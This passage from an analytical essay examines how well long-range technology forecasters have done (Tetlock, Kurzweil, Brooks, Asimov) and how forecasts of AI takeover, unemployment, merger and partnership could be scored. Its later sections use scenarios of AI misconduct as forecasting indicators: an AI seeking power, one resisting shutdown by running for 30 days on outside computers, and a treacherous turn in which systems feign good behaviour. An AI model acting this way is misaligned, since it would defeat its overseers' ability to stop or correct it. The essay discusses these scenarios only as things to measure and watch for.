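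The study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence that anyone can forecast such events 25 years ahead, but it is limited. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and its nuclear results depend heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that the questions were easy and the period was calm. AI, by contrast, has been changing quickly, and some of the outcomes forecast for it have never happened before.

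One reason for the difference between the subjects may be that scientists understand how to build a bomb better than anyone understands why borders move. But building one also depends on a political decision, and the experts seem to have judged governments well too. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

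The same forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear war over 25 years. The proliferation experts gave an average of 11%, and the others gave 18%. The experts scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem, because the lowest estimate scores best as long as no catastrophe happens.

For events like these, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*) if an event with stated probability *p* happens. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 10%. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the forecaster who gave 1% does twice as badly.

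### What improves a forecast

Averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy because their individual errors partly cancel out, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the averages beat most of the individual forecasters, and averaging helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead.

Forecasters can also improve by calculating how risk accumulates over time. If something has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is a mistake to add the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or to reuse the yearly figure of 1%. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods.

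More is known about short-range forecasts. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran tournaments with questions that mostly closed within six months. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics. They also benefited from probability training and teamwork, and spent more time updating their forecasts.

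About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters did considerably better, and were about as accurate as they were four months before closing. This suggests that their accuracy might decline slowly over longer periods, but it is weak evidence about forecasts for the 2040s. Updating a forecast is less useful for decisions that people can't reverse. A government that builds a power station for a data centre has to rely on the forecast it has when it builds.

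### Inventions and their effects

Forecasters have done best at predicting that new information technology would exist. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate for computers and robots than for other technologies. Predicting how people will use an invention is harder. *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of lecture notes from Clemson University, points out that different societies can use the same technology differently and that people often need time to decide what an invention is for. The Triple Revolution committee, for example, foresaw the spread of computers but not the new jobs that followed.

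Mullins's results for technology (37%) and the economy (18%) fit this pattern, but they don't directly compare forecasts of inventions with forecasts of their effects. Some social forecasts are also easier than others. Demographers did best of all, partly because most people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born. Forecasts seem to do better when they extend a steady trend, such as the ageing of a population or the falling price of computing, and worse when the result depends on how people respond to a change.

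Most of the claims in the four AI forecasts depend on how people respond to the technology. Mass unemployment depends on what employers do and what customers buy, and partnership depends on which designs companies adopt and which laws governments pass. A takeover depends partly on how well people defend themselves. The merger forecast depends more on inventions, but many of them are medical or physical, and those have been harder to predict than computers. A good record of forecasting chips is therefore little reason to trust the same person's dates for implants, drugs or jobs.

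These success rates also leave out everything the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation of their study than the vagueness of the forecasts. An army could read ten correct forecasts about tanks and still lose a war to a weapon that none of them mentioned. Similarly, all four AI forecasts could turn out wrong because of something none of them describes.

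## How Ray Kurzweil and other individual forecasters scored

Ray Kurzweil's record is easier to examine than most because many of his predictions had dates that have now passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Estimates of his success rate range from 7% to 94%.

Kurzweil's own scores are the highest. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critique in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his book. He called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, which together make 94%. In October 2010, Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* listed 147 predictions for 2009 from the same book. He graded 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups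 add up to 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

Other people graded Kurzweil's predictions less generously. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers from a website called Youtopia graded them separately. In 2020 Armstrong published a similar test of the predictions for 2019, in which 34 volunteers graded 105 statements. They marked 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (figures rounded).

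The 7% comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022. An article praising Kurzweil had repeated the 86% claim and cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions, so Luu graded that list.

| Judge | Predictions | Right, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
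| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% are for different lists of predictions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the first four rows all cover what one book said about one year. The two groups of volunteers judged the same statements on the same scale, and their scores differed by 12 points, which gives an idea of how much a score depends on who is judging. The rest of the gap between their scores and Kurzweil's comes largely from how they and Kurzweil read his sentences.

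### Three sentences under different rules

Three of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, slightly shortened, show how this works:

- Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes, and are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery.
- Intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional.
- People who speak different languages commonly use translation software to talk by phone.

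A grader has to decide whether a sentence with two claims is one prediction or two, how widespread something must be to count as "common", and whether it may arrive late. The table grades each claim by a strict standard and a lenient one. A claim meets the strict standard if it was true, in the everyday sense of its words, by the end of 2009. It meets the lenient standard if any product that fits it was on sale or about to be.

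| Claim | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Computers come in many sizes and shapes | Right | Right |
| They are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | Wrong | Right, counting phones in pockets and music players clipped to sleeves |
| Intelligent roads are in use | Wrong | Wrong |
| Local roads are mostly conventional | Right | Right |
| Translating phones are commonly used | Wrong | Right, since translation apps were on sale |
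| **Score if each claim counts separately** | **2 of 5 (40%)** | **4 of 5 (80%)** |
| **Score if the whole sentence must be right** | **0 of 3 (0%)** | **2 of 3 (67%)** |

The same three sentences can therefore score from 0% to 80%, depending on the scoring rules. Critics had already disputed these sentences, so the rules affect their score more than they would affect a score for the whole book.

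Splitting sentences helped Kurzweil with the roads, because he got credit for predicting that most local roads would stay as they were. But it can also lower his score. In the test for 2019, five statements were false according to every volunteer who graded them, and all five were about virtual reality so convincing that people would use it for phone calls, medical examinations and sex. This was one mistake about one technology, but it counted five times. A forecaster could likewise raise his score by predicting faster chips in laptops, phones and supercomputers separately and getting credit three times.

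### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil complains that his critics choose their examples selectively. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil considers right. His objection is fair against an article that picks out a few failures, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's assessment, because the volunteers graded the whole set.

He also says critics misread ordinary words. He predicted that displays that project images onto the eye would exist, not that they would be common, and a few existed in 2009, so he was right about those. He is less convincing where he wrote "common" or "most". He defends his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by pointing to image sensors and a few other products, but he also cites a forecast that the main type would make up only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

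Kurzweil also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He counts music players and cameras as portable computers, and points out that the full passage describes devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. Few music players or cameras did any of those things in 2009, so that description excludes some of the devices he needs to reach "most".

Finally, he argues that the book makes predictions by decade, so something he predicted for 2009 may arrive a few years later and still count as correct. That is reasonable, since the book has one chapter for each decade, but it makes little difference to his total because he would still claim 78% without the 12 late arrivals. Most of his disagreement with Armstrong's volunteers is therefore about what had happened by 2009 and what he had meant.

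A correct prediction may still have been easy to make. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of information, but Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. In 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" into clothes and surroundings by 2010, but if smartphones are enough to make this true, it was already true in 2005.

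### Whether ten years is a small error

Many of the things Kurzweil predicted for 2009 were normal by 2019, and his supporters sometimes say that he is right about what will happen and only about ten years early. But a ten-year forecast that takes twenty years to come true overestimated the speed of change by a factor of two. In the studies by Fye and Mullins, a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count as correct.

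In 2005, Kurzweil forecast a Singularity in 2045. That date would move to 2055 if his predictions are always ten years early, or to 2085 if things always take twice as long as he expects. His predictions for 2019 can help show which is the case, since they should mostly be true by 2029 in the first case and by 2039 in the second.

Neither correction is likely to fit every forecast. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that speech recognition and machine translation had reached, just in time, roughly the level Kurzweil expected for 2019, but that the carbon nanotube chips he expected were not close to arriving. Automatic translation of ordinary phone calls reached a leading smartphone in 2024, about 15 years later than Kurzweil predicted.

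By Kurzweil's own standard, ten years is a large error. He says he began studying trends because most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the inventors can't make them work. A self-driving car startup that relied on his dates would probably have run out of money before the cars arrived. A ten-year error matters less to someone who only wants to know which technologies to expect eventually.

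If a grader ignores lateness, Kurzweil's score will tend to rise every year whatever the merits of his theory. For example, he predicted that most teaching would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019, true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic, and false again once schools reopened. A grader who ignores lateness would count it as a success.

### Brooks and the forecast of slowness

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, made the opposite kind of forecast. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every January until 2050.

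He mainly predicts that something will happen "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. The tables contain 53 dates, and for 42 of them he predicts only that something will not happen before then. Someone who expected no progress at all would get nearly all of those right.

He has done well on most of the dates that have passed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he also checks forecasts about self-driving cars that he collected from industry executives in 2017. Eighteen had deadlines up to 2025, and by his count none had come true. Some of his own results are:

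| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A US company launches people into orbit | 2019–2021 | Right: SpaceX did it in 2020 |
| A second US company does so | By 2022 | Wrong: Boeing did it in 2024 |
| Tourists fly to the edge of space every week | By 2026 | Wrong: both companies stopped flying |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | On course: under 8.5% in 2025 |
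| Driverless taxis run in 50 big US cities | No earlier than 2028 | On course: five cities in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in a big US city pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |

Brooks grades himself, as Kurzweil does, and this affected the result in the last row. He conceded in January 2025 that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast, eight years ahead of his date. He gave himself a new grade, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking himself wrong. The grade is for cases where something seems to have happened but isn't what people expected. Waymo's cars sometimes get guidance from remote staff, and Brooks says that in 2018 everyone understood "driverless" to rule this out. He also finds that the cars often don't stop at his door.

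Both objections have some merit, but the 2018 table didn't mention remote staff. Brooks's argument is similar to Kurzweil's defence of "common", except that Kurzweil reads his own words loosely so that an event counts as having happened, while Brooks reads his strictly so that it doesn't. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) accepts taxis with remote help when he grades his prediction about 50 cities, because he thinks he will be right even if he counts them. If he also accepted them in San Francisco, he would have been much too pessimistic.

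The same update, from July 2026, grades seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 before their dates have passed. He is probably right about them. Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have to reach 50 during 2027 to prove him wrong. But a forecaster who grades his own predictions early removes the chance of a surprise, and allowing for surprises is a large part of a test's purpose. Nineteen predictions remain, none dated before 2030.

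Brooks changed the standard by which he scored his prediction about AI research. In 2018 he wrote that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would arrive between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he noted that every candidate derived from deep learning and wrote that if nothing else came, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". He also thought large language models were less important than people imagined. ChatGPT came out that November, and he now counts language models as the next big thing and his prediction as correct. Language models are deep learning systems, so by his 2022 standard he should have marked himself down.

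He sometimes grades himself harshly, too. He predicted that by 2025 people would be able to buy a conversational machine with a long memory that didn't fall into repetitive patterns. He marks this as too optimistic, though a lenient judge would call it a success because ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since 2025. He also questions some of his successes. He correctly predicted that garages where cars park themselves would not appear before 2023, but asked whether he deserved credit when nobody was trying to build them.

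Brooks's record is good evidence that machines that have to work in streets and homes spread slowly. It is weaker evidence about software, because his worst misjudgement was about language models, even though he had worked in AI for more than forty years.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 the firm Arb Research graded the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work to find out whether long-range forecasters had done well enough to be worth listening to.

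| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 13 | 41 | 7 | 24% |

Asimov's rate is 35% if the ambiguous cases all count as wrong and 56% if they all count as right. Heinlein does worst under any of these rules. In 1950 he foresaw a telephone small enough for a handbag, but also expected people to have explored the solar system by 2000. Asimov was often more cautious. In 1964 he wrote that robots would exist in 2014 but be neither common nor very good.

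Leaving out the undecided grades puts Kurzweil on the same scale as Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. His predictions for 2009 then score 48% with Armstrong's volunteers and 34% with the Youtopia group, and his predictions for 2019 score 26%. His ten-year predictions look about as accurate as Asimov's and Clarke's, while his twenty-year predictions look about as poor as Heinlein's. The comparison is rough because different people did the grading and the other writers were often predicting further ahead.

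A rate near 50% is also better than it sounds, because these were not yes-or-no questions, which guessing would get right half the time. Most detailed predictions that someone might invent would be false, so being right 45% of the time can take considerable knowledge. It takes very little if the predictions are like the one about local roads.

### What separated better forecasters from worse ones

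Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid choosing them for their results. All those he could score did badly. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave 3% to the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% to Patrick Dixon, who advises businesses on trends. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

For comparison, Luu chose some successful forecasters from memory. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50%. Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets against claims he thinks are rash, got 100%. Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft gave too few dates for Luu to calculate a percentage, but he was impressed by how well they had judged which technologies would matter.

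Luu found that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. They rarely examined their mistakes, and they promoted new predictions by citing a few old ones that had come true. The better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and tended to learn from their errors.

This explanation is plausible, but Luu admits that the way he chose the forecasters could have biased it. He remembered Yegge and Gates because they had been right. Plenty of other engineers at the time also knew their subjects in depth, and those who were wrong are easier to forget, so the comparison can't show how much knowledge helps. A fair test would choose people for their knowledge before anyone looked at their predictions. Tetlock came closer to doing this, and on his longer-range questions specialists did no better than people from other fields.

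Caplan earned his perfect score by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and then betting that things would stay roughly normal. This approach shows good judgement about which claims are extreme, and it usually wins. But like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, it gives little warning of the rare change that does happen when predicted.

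## How far each of the four forecasts can be tested

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had a date, so people could grade them, even if the graders disagreed about what he meant. Most public statements of the four forecasts need rewriting before anyone can grade them. Each needs to specify what to measure, a threshold, a date and a source for the measurement.

### The four claims as questions

| Forecast | Public statement | Question | Source |
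|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Hinton: a 10–20% chance of human extinction within thirty years (2024) | By the end of 2054, will AI have caused the human population to fall below 5,000? | Any surviving record |
| Merger | Kurzweil: longevity escape velocity by 2032 | In any country of over five million people, will life expectancy at 65 rise by at least five years between 2032 and 2037? | Human Mortality Database |
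| No work | Yampolskiy: 99% unemployment by 2030 | In December 2030, will fewer than 10% of American adults have a job? | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Partnership | Ríos: people will still be the world's "hegemonic and proactive entities" in 2040 | In 2040, will human supervisors in hospitals and banks catch at least 90% of the errors that inspectors plant in AI decisions? | None yet |

The threshold of 5,000 people comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which used it in a study of AI risk with a deadline of 2100. It makes extinction easier to define, but it leaves out every takeover that most people survive. Those could be covered by another question, such as whether AI systems will have run a country's armed forces for a year against its government's orders. A yes would still not show that the machines had lasting control, because people might regain it after that year.

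The merger question covers five years because a single year's change in life expectancy can be misleading. American life expectancy rose by 1.1 years in 2022, mainly because fewer people died of Covid, so a question about whether it would rise by more than a year in 2022 would have resolved as yes without any progress against ageing. The rewritten question doesn't cover implants, and it applies to whole countries, whereas Kurzweil has limited his claim to the most diligent people. Researchers could test his narrower claim by enrolling 100,000 such people and tracking their death rate. With ordinary ageing, the rate would rise by about 10% a year, or about 60% over five years (1.1⁵ = 1.61), but at escape velocity it would stay roughly flat.

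The 10% threshold in the unemployment question favors Yampolskiy, who expects far fewer adults than that to have jobs. But the question doesn't specify a cause, so a fall in employment due to war or widespread voluntary early retirement would count as much as one due to automation. The partnership question doesn't specify whose goals the system must serve. A supervisor could catch every planted error in a system that serves someone else's goals or its own.

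A source named to settle a forecast can also fail to provide the figure needed. Open Philanthropy cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000. Researchers found two sources, but their figures disagreed and one covered only people aged 15 and older. The 2025 US government shutdown stopped the October household survey, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. A long-range question should therefore name a backup source and a backup date.

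Some forecasting questions cannot be resolved even over short periods. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an expert checked 100 AI-written questions and concluded that three had no valid answer. The automated resolver had flagged only one of them.

### Finding the hidden assumption

Armstrong and Sotala also recommend looking for assumptions that a forecaster relies on without stating them. Their example is the philosopher John Lucas, who argued that AI is impossible because a consistent formal system can't prove certain statements about itself that people can see are true. Lucas assumes that a real computer program behaves more like a perfect logical system than like a person, who is often inconsistent and copes anyway. People who disagree about his conclusion can then argue about that assumption.

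Hanson's forecast of mass unemployment has several hidden assumptions:

- The AI can do physical work, or can cheaply run robots that do it.
- Governments let employers replace people.
- Customers don't pay much extra for a human.
- Wages can't fall far enough to keep people in work.

An economist might reject the third of these assumptions and accept the other three. She and Hanson should then measure how much people spend on human service when a machine offers the same service for less. Armstrong and Sotala warn that this exercise can turn a forecast into a hundred pages of special cases. They would stop once most of the people involved agree that the listed assumptions are their real points of disagreement.

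To test a forecast based on a trend, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores, then checking whether the trend would have survived. By their account, Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Kurzweil's dates for medicine do worse on this test. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the United States began to require proof that new drugs work. Without that disaster, drugs might have reached patients years sooner, so a theory that treats medical progress as a smooth curve has to assume such laws hardly matter.

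### Why takeover is the hardest to score

Suppose one forecaster gives takeover by 2054 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If no takeover has happened by then, the odds that the first forecaster had the better estimate rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. We can observe only one such result, but an observer starting at even odds would need 32 independent ones to reach odds of 20 to 1 (1.1³² ≈ 21).

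If a takeover happens, the odds shift by a factor of ten (0.10/0.01) towards the forecaster who said 10% and away from the one who said 1%. But nobody may survive to record the result, or the machines may not let anyone publish it. Even if the true probability is 10%, there is a 90% chance that no takeover will happen, which would favour the forecaster who said 1%.

The unemployment forecast is much easier to score. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% runs until May 2030, and the American government is due to publish 42 more monthly unemployment rates by then. The survey behind these rates is accurate to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so it can easily distinguish 5% from 10%. Each month's rate is usually close to the previous month's, so the 42 figures are not 42 separate tests. But a forecaster who expects a gradual rise can use them to find out within a year or two whether it has started.

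The merger and partnership forecasts are easier to test than takeover but harder to test than mass unemployment. Merger can be partly checked against death statistics, which are compiled as carefully as job statistics, but it also involves implants and copied minds, for which no statistics exist. Partnership has no official measure, and the claim that people will *stay* in charge could be proved wrong at any time but never conclusively proved right.

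### Obstacles that all four share

**Distant dates.** Hinton's forecast runs to the end of 2054, when he will be 107, and Kurzweil's to 2045, when he will be 97. Armstrong and Sotala report a common explanation for why so many people expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years: a date that close makes their work seem important, but is far enough away that they can't be proved wrong during their careers. This may be unfair to people who sincerely expect a distant event, but they too have little to lose if they are wrong. They would have more to lose if they also predicted some of the steps along the way.

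Yudkowsky and Soares forecast what will happen if someone builds superintelligence. If governments ban it and nobody builds it, their forecast will never be tested, and neither will forecasts that it would be safe.

Warnings that change the outcome are hard to test. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired a great deal of software that couldn't handle the year 2000, and little went wrong. People still argue about whether the warnings were exaggerated or had worked. Some countries did far less repair and also had few failures, which suggests some exaggeration. Forecasts of an AI takeover can't be checked with a similar comparison, because there is only one world to observe.

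A forecaster who expects her warning to influence governments also has to decide which probability to publish. Suppose she thinks the risk of takeover is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and that her warning has a 60% chance of making them act. Her overall estimate is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%. Publishing the 20% and the 5% separately would be more useful, although only one of them can be tested, because governments will either act or not.

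A forecast can also help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law began as an observation and became a target, because chip makers knew they would fall behind if they missed it. Forecasts that AGI is close attract money and researchers, which may bring it closer. A confident forecast that people will stay in charge could help make itself false by making them careless about keeping control.

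A forecast that AGI is far away can never fail if people can change the definition of AGI whenever a machine meets it. Human experts score about 90% on the MMLU exam questions. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Few people concluded that AGI had nearly arrived, and the doubters may have been right, since passing exams turned out to require less than they had thought. Companies are tempted to do the opposite and lower the standard until their product meets it. Fixing the test in advance prevents both problems.

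Musk's company Tesla is developing the kind of robots he says will make work optional, and Amodei's company sells the software he says may eliminate office jobs. They could still be right, but they shouldn't choose who judges their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for the test learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score on it. People who warn about AI have interests too, since someone who has predicted disaster for twenty years would be embarrassed to retract the prediction.

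### Leading indicators

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had specialists rate research questions about AI forecasting, and the question of how best to validate such forecasts scored highest, at 4.62 out of 5. Only eight people rated that question, but the obstacles above may explain its high score. One way to test a forecast is to look for leading indicators, which are early, measurable events that are more likely if that forecast is right than if its rival is.

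Suppose an observer gives the takeover forecast a 20% chance of being right and the partnership forecast, in which people stay in charge, an 80% chance. She chooses an indicator that has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the takeover forecast is right and a 30% chance if the partnership forecast is. (The numbers are invented.) Her odds on takeover start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If the indicator appears, she multiplies them by 60/30 and gets 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. If it doesn't appear, she multiplies them by 40/70 and gets 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

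If three independent indicators of this strength all appeared, they would multiply the odds by eight and raise her estimate to 67%. Three reports of the same incident would count as only one indicator. The absence of a rare indicator should change her estimate very little. If the chances had been 6% and 3% instead of 60% and 30%, seeing the indicator would still double the odds, but not seeing it would lower her estimate only from 20% to 19.5%.

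She needs to write down the 60% and the 30% beforehand, or each side can later claim to have expected whatever happened. Someone who believes in Bostrom's treacherous turn, for example, could say that dangerous machines were bound to behave well until 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find good indicators by interviewing 21 specialists and three highly skilled forecasters, mostly about what would change their minds on AI-caused extinction. It used the interviews to write 75 questions about possible events. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The scores below are percentages of the maximum possible value of information, so an event that would change minds but is very unlikely scores low.

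| Question | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 2050 | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement, the internet, work or housing? | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Does revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable or destroy an expensive AI because it seeks power? | 2050 | 1.59% |
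| Does a computer pass Kurzweil's version of the Turing test? | 2029 | 0.27% |

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The scores are still low, and eight people are too few for the exact figures to be reliable. But the comparison shows that a question can be popular and precise and still provide little information about extinction.

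People may disagree about whether an indicator signals more risk or less. The specialists thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI cut many people off from money or voting by 2030 than if it didn't. A commenter objected that such a shock might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six specialists had answered each question. It added that in its earlier project with concerned participants and sceptics, the concerned group expected less risk after incidents that killed many people or caused great damage.

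### Conditional questions and bets

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the 5,000-person question alongside four of these indicators. For each indicator, people give one probability of the population collapse if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Once the indicator resolves, one forecast becomes void and the other stays open until 2100. The forecasts therefore show early how strongly people link the indicator to the collapse, but not whether they are right.

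The difference between two such forecasts doesn't measure cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate this with mask mandates in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). A forecaster might expect more Covid deaths in places with a mandate, even if she is sure masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, people could forecast a higher risk of takeover if governments pass strict AI laws, because governments would pass them after a frightening accident. Karger and colleagues suggest having forecasters assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. That isolates the effect of the law, but nobody can observe what happens both with and without it.

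People who bet publicly on a forecast have to agree on how to test it. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules settle most of what his prediction leaves open. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, with two hours for each interview, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

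Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win, so when Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan, the sceptic, paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, the terms favour Yudkowsky only if the chance of the end is above 50%. For Caplan, the bet is like a loan that earns about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone short of money might accept Yudkowsky's side without believing in the danger, so the terms are weaker evidence of beliefs than they seem.

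### Scoring forecasts against a panel

Karger and colleagues propose a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve soon. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams, and each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to study the question carefully, her best guess about that team's median should match her best guess about the truth.

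This method can reward laziness. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters have to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three lazily answer zero, they agree and get the best possible score. The method therefore needs at least one person whom the others know to be diligent. It also discourages people from using private knowledge. An employee who had seen an alarming unpublished test at an AI company would score best by forecasting as if she hadn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team doesn't solve the problem of company secrets, though.

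In their first experiment, people scored in this way were about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than an unscored group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results very promising but questions whether they would hold outside that experiment. In a second study, forecasters ranked 13 American policies by how much they would reduce Covid deaths. The review notes that this study only demonstrates the method, because nobody can observe the policies' true effects.

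The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also had participants predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the people who did this best gave much lower probabilities of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave 0.4% and the worst fifth 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

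The paper suggests that the best predictors probably understand their opponents' arguments better, but their scores could have another explanation. People tend to assume that others share their views, so someone with an unusually high estimate will guess too high for everyone else and score badly, even if she is right about the risk. Scoring against a panel also can't detect an error that the whole panel shares.

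The other panel in this method works at the same time as the forecasters. Organisers could also use a later panel, which would know more. The Forecasting Research Institute does this when its experts predict what share of their panel will call AI progress "rapid" in 2030. But a later panel can only shorten the wait, and one asked in 2030 about takeover in 2054 would still be giving opinions.

### What to watch from 2027 to 2030

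A single indicator rarely does much to distinguish two forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's advice to develop clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which future is emerging. The thresholds below are suggestions, and each event would have to happen by the end of 2030.

| Forecast | Indicator | If it happens | If it doesn't |
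|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | An AI keeps running for 30 days on outside computers after its developer tries to stop it | People can lose control of one system for weeks | Weak reassurance, since later systems may be more capable |
| Merger | Healthy people with implants do ordinary computer work faster than they can with hands and voice | Implants have begun to improve on normal abilities | Kurzweil's dates for the 2030s look too early |
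| Merger | A large trial finds that a treatment cuts deaths from all causes by a fifth in people over 65 | Medicine may be able to slow ageing | The 2032 date has little support |
| No work | Under 75% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have jobs in a year when the economy grows by over 3% | Machines are probably replacing workers faster than new work appears | Mass unemployment is not close, but could come later |
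| Partnership | In most new medical trials, doctors with the latest AI beat the AI alone | People still improve on the machine | Keeping doctors in charge may cost accuracy |
| Partnership | AI clearly beats superforecasters at geopolitical questions over a full year | A prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor has failed | Their version of partnership gains some support |

The employment indicator leaves out most students and pensioners, so an ageing population can't produce a false alarm. The growth condition helps rule out recessions. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the share of this age group with jobs was also about 75%, but the economy grew by less than 3%.

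If the ageing trial cut the risk of death by a fifth, it would be a major medical success but still fall well short of escape velocity, because a single cut of that size would only return people to the risk they faced a little over two years earlier.

Several indicators fit more than one forecast. An AI that beat the best human forecasters would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, but people who predict takeover, merger or mass unemployment would all expect it, so it wouldn't help much in choosing among those three. The runaway AI is a more specific indicator, but how to interpret it depends on what happens next. If engineers removed it on the 31st day and then found a way to prevent a repeat, supporters of partnership could reasonably count the episode as evidence for their forecast.
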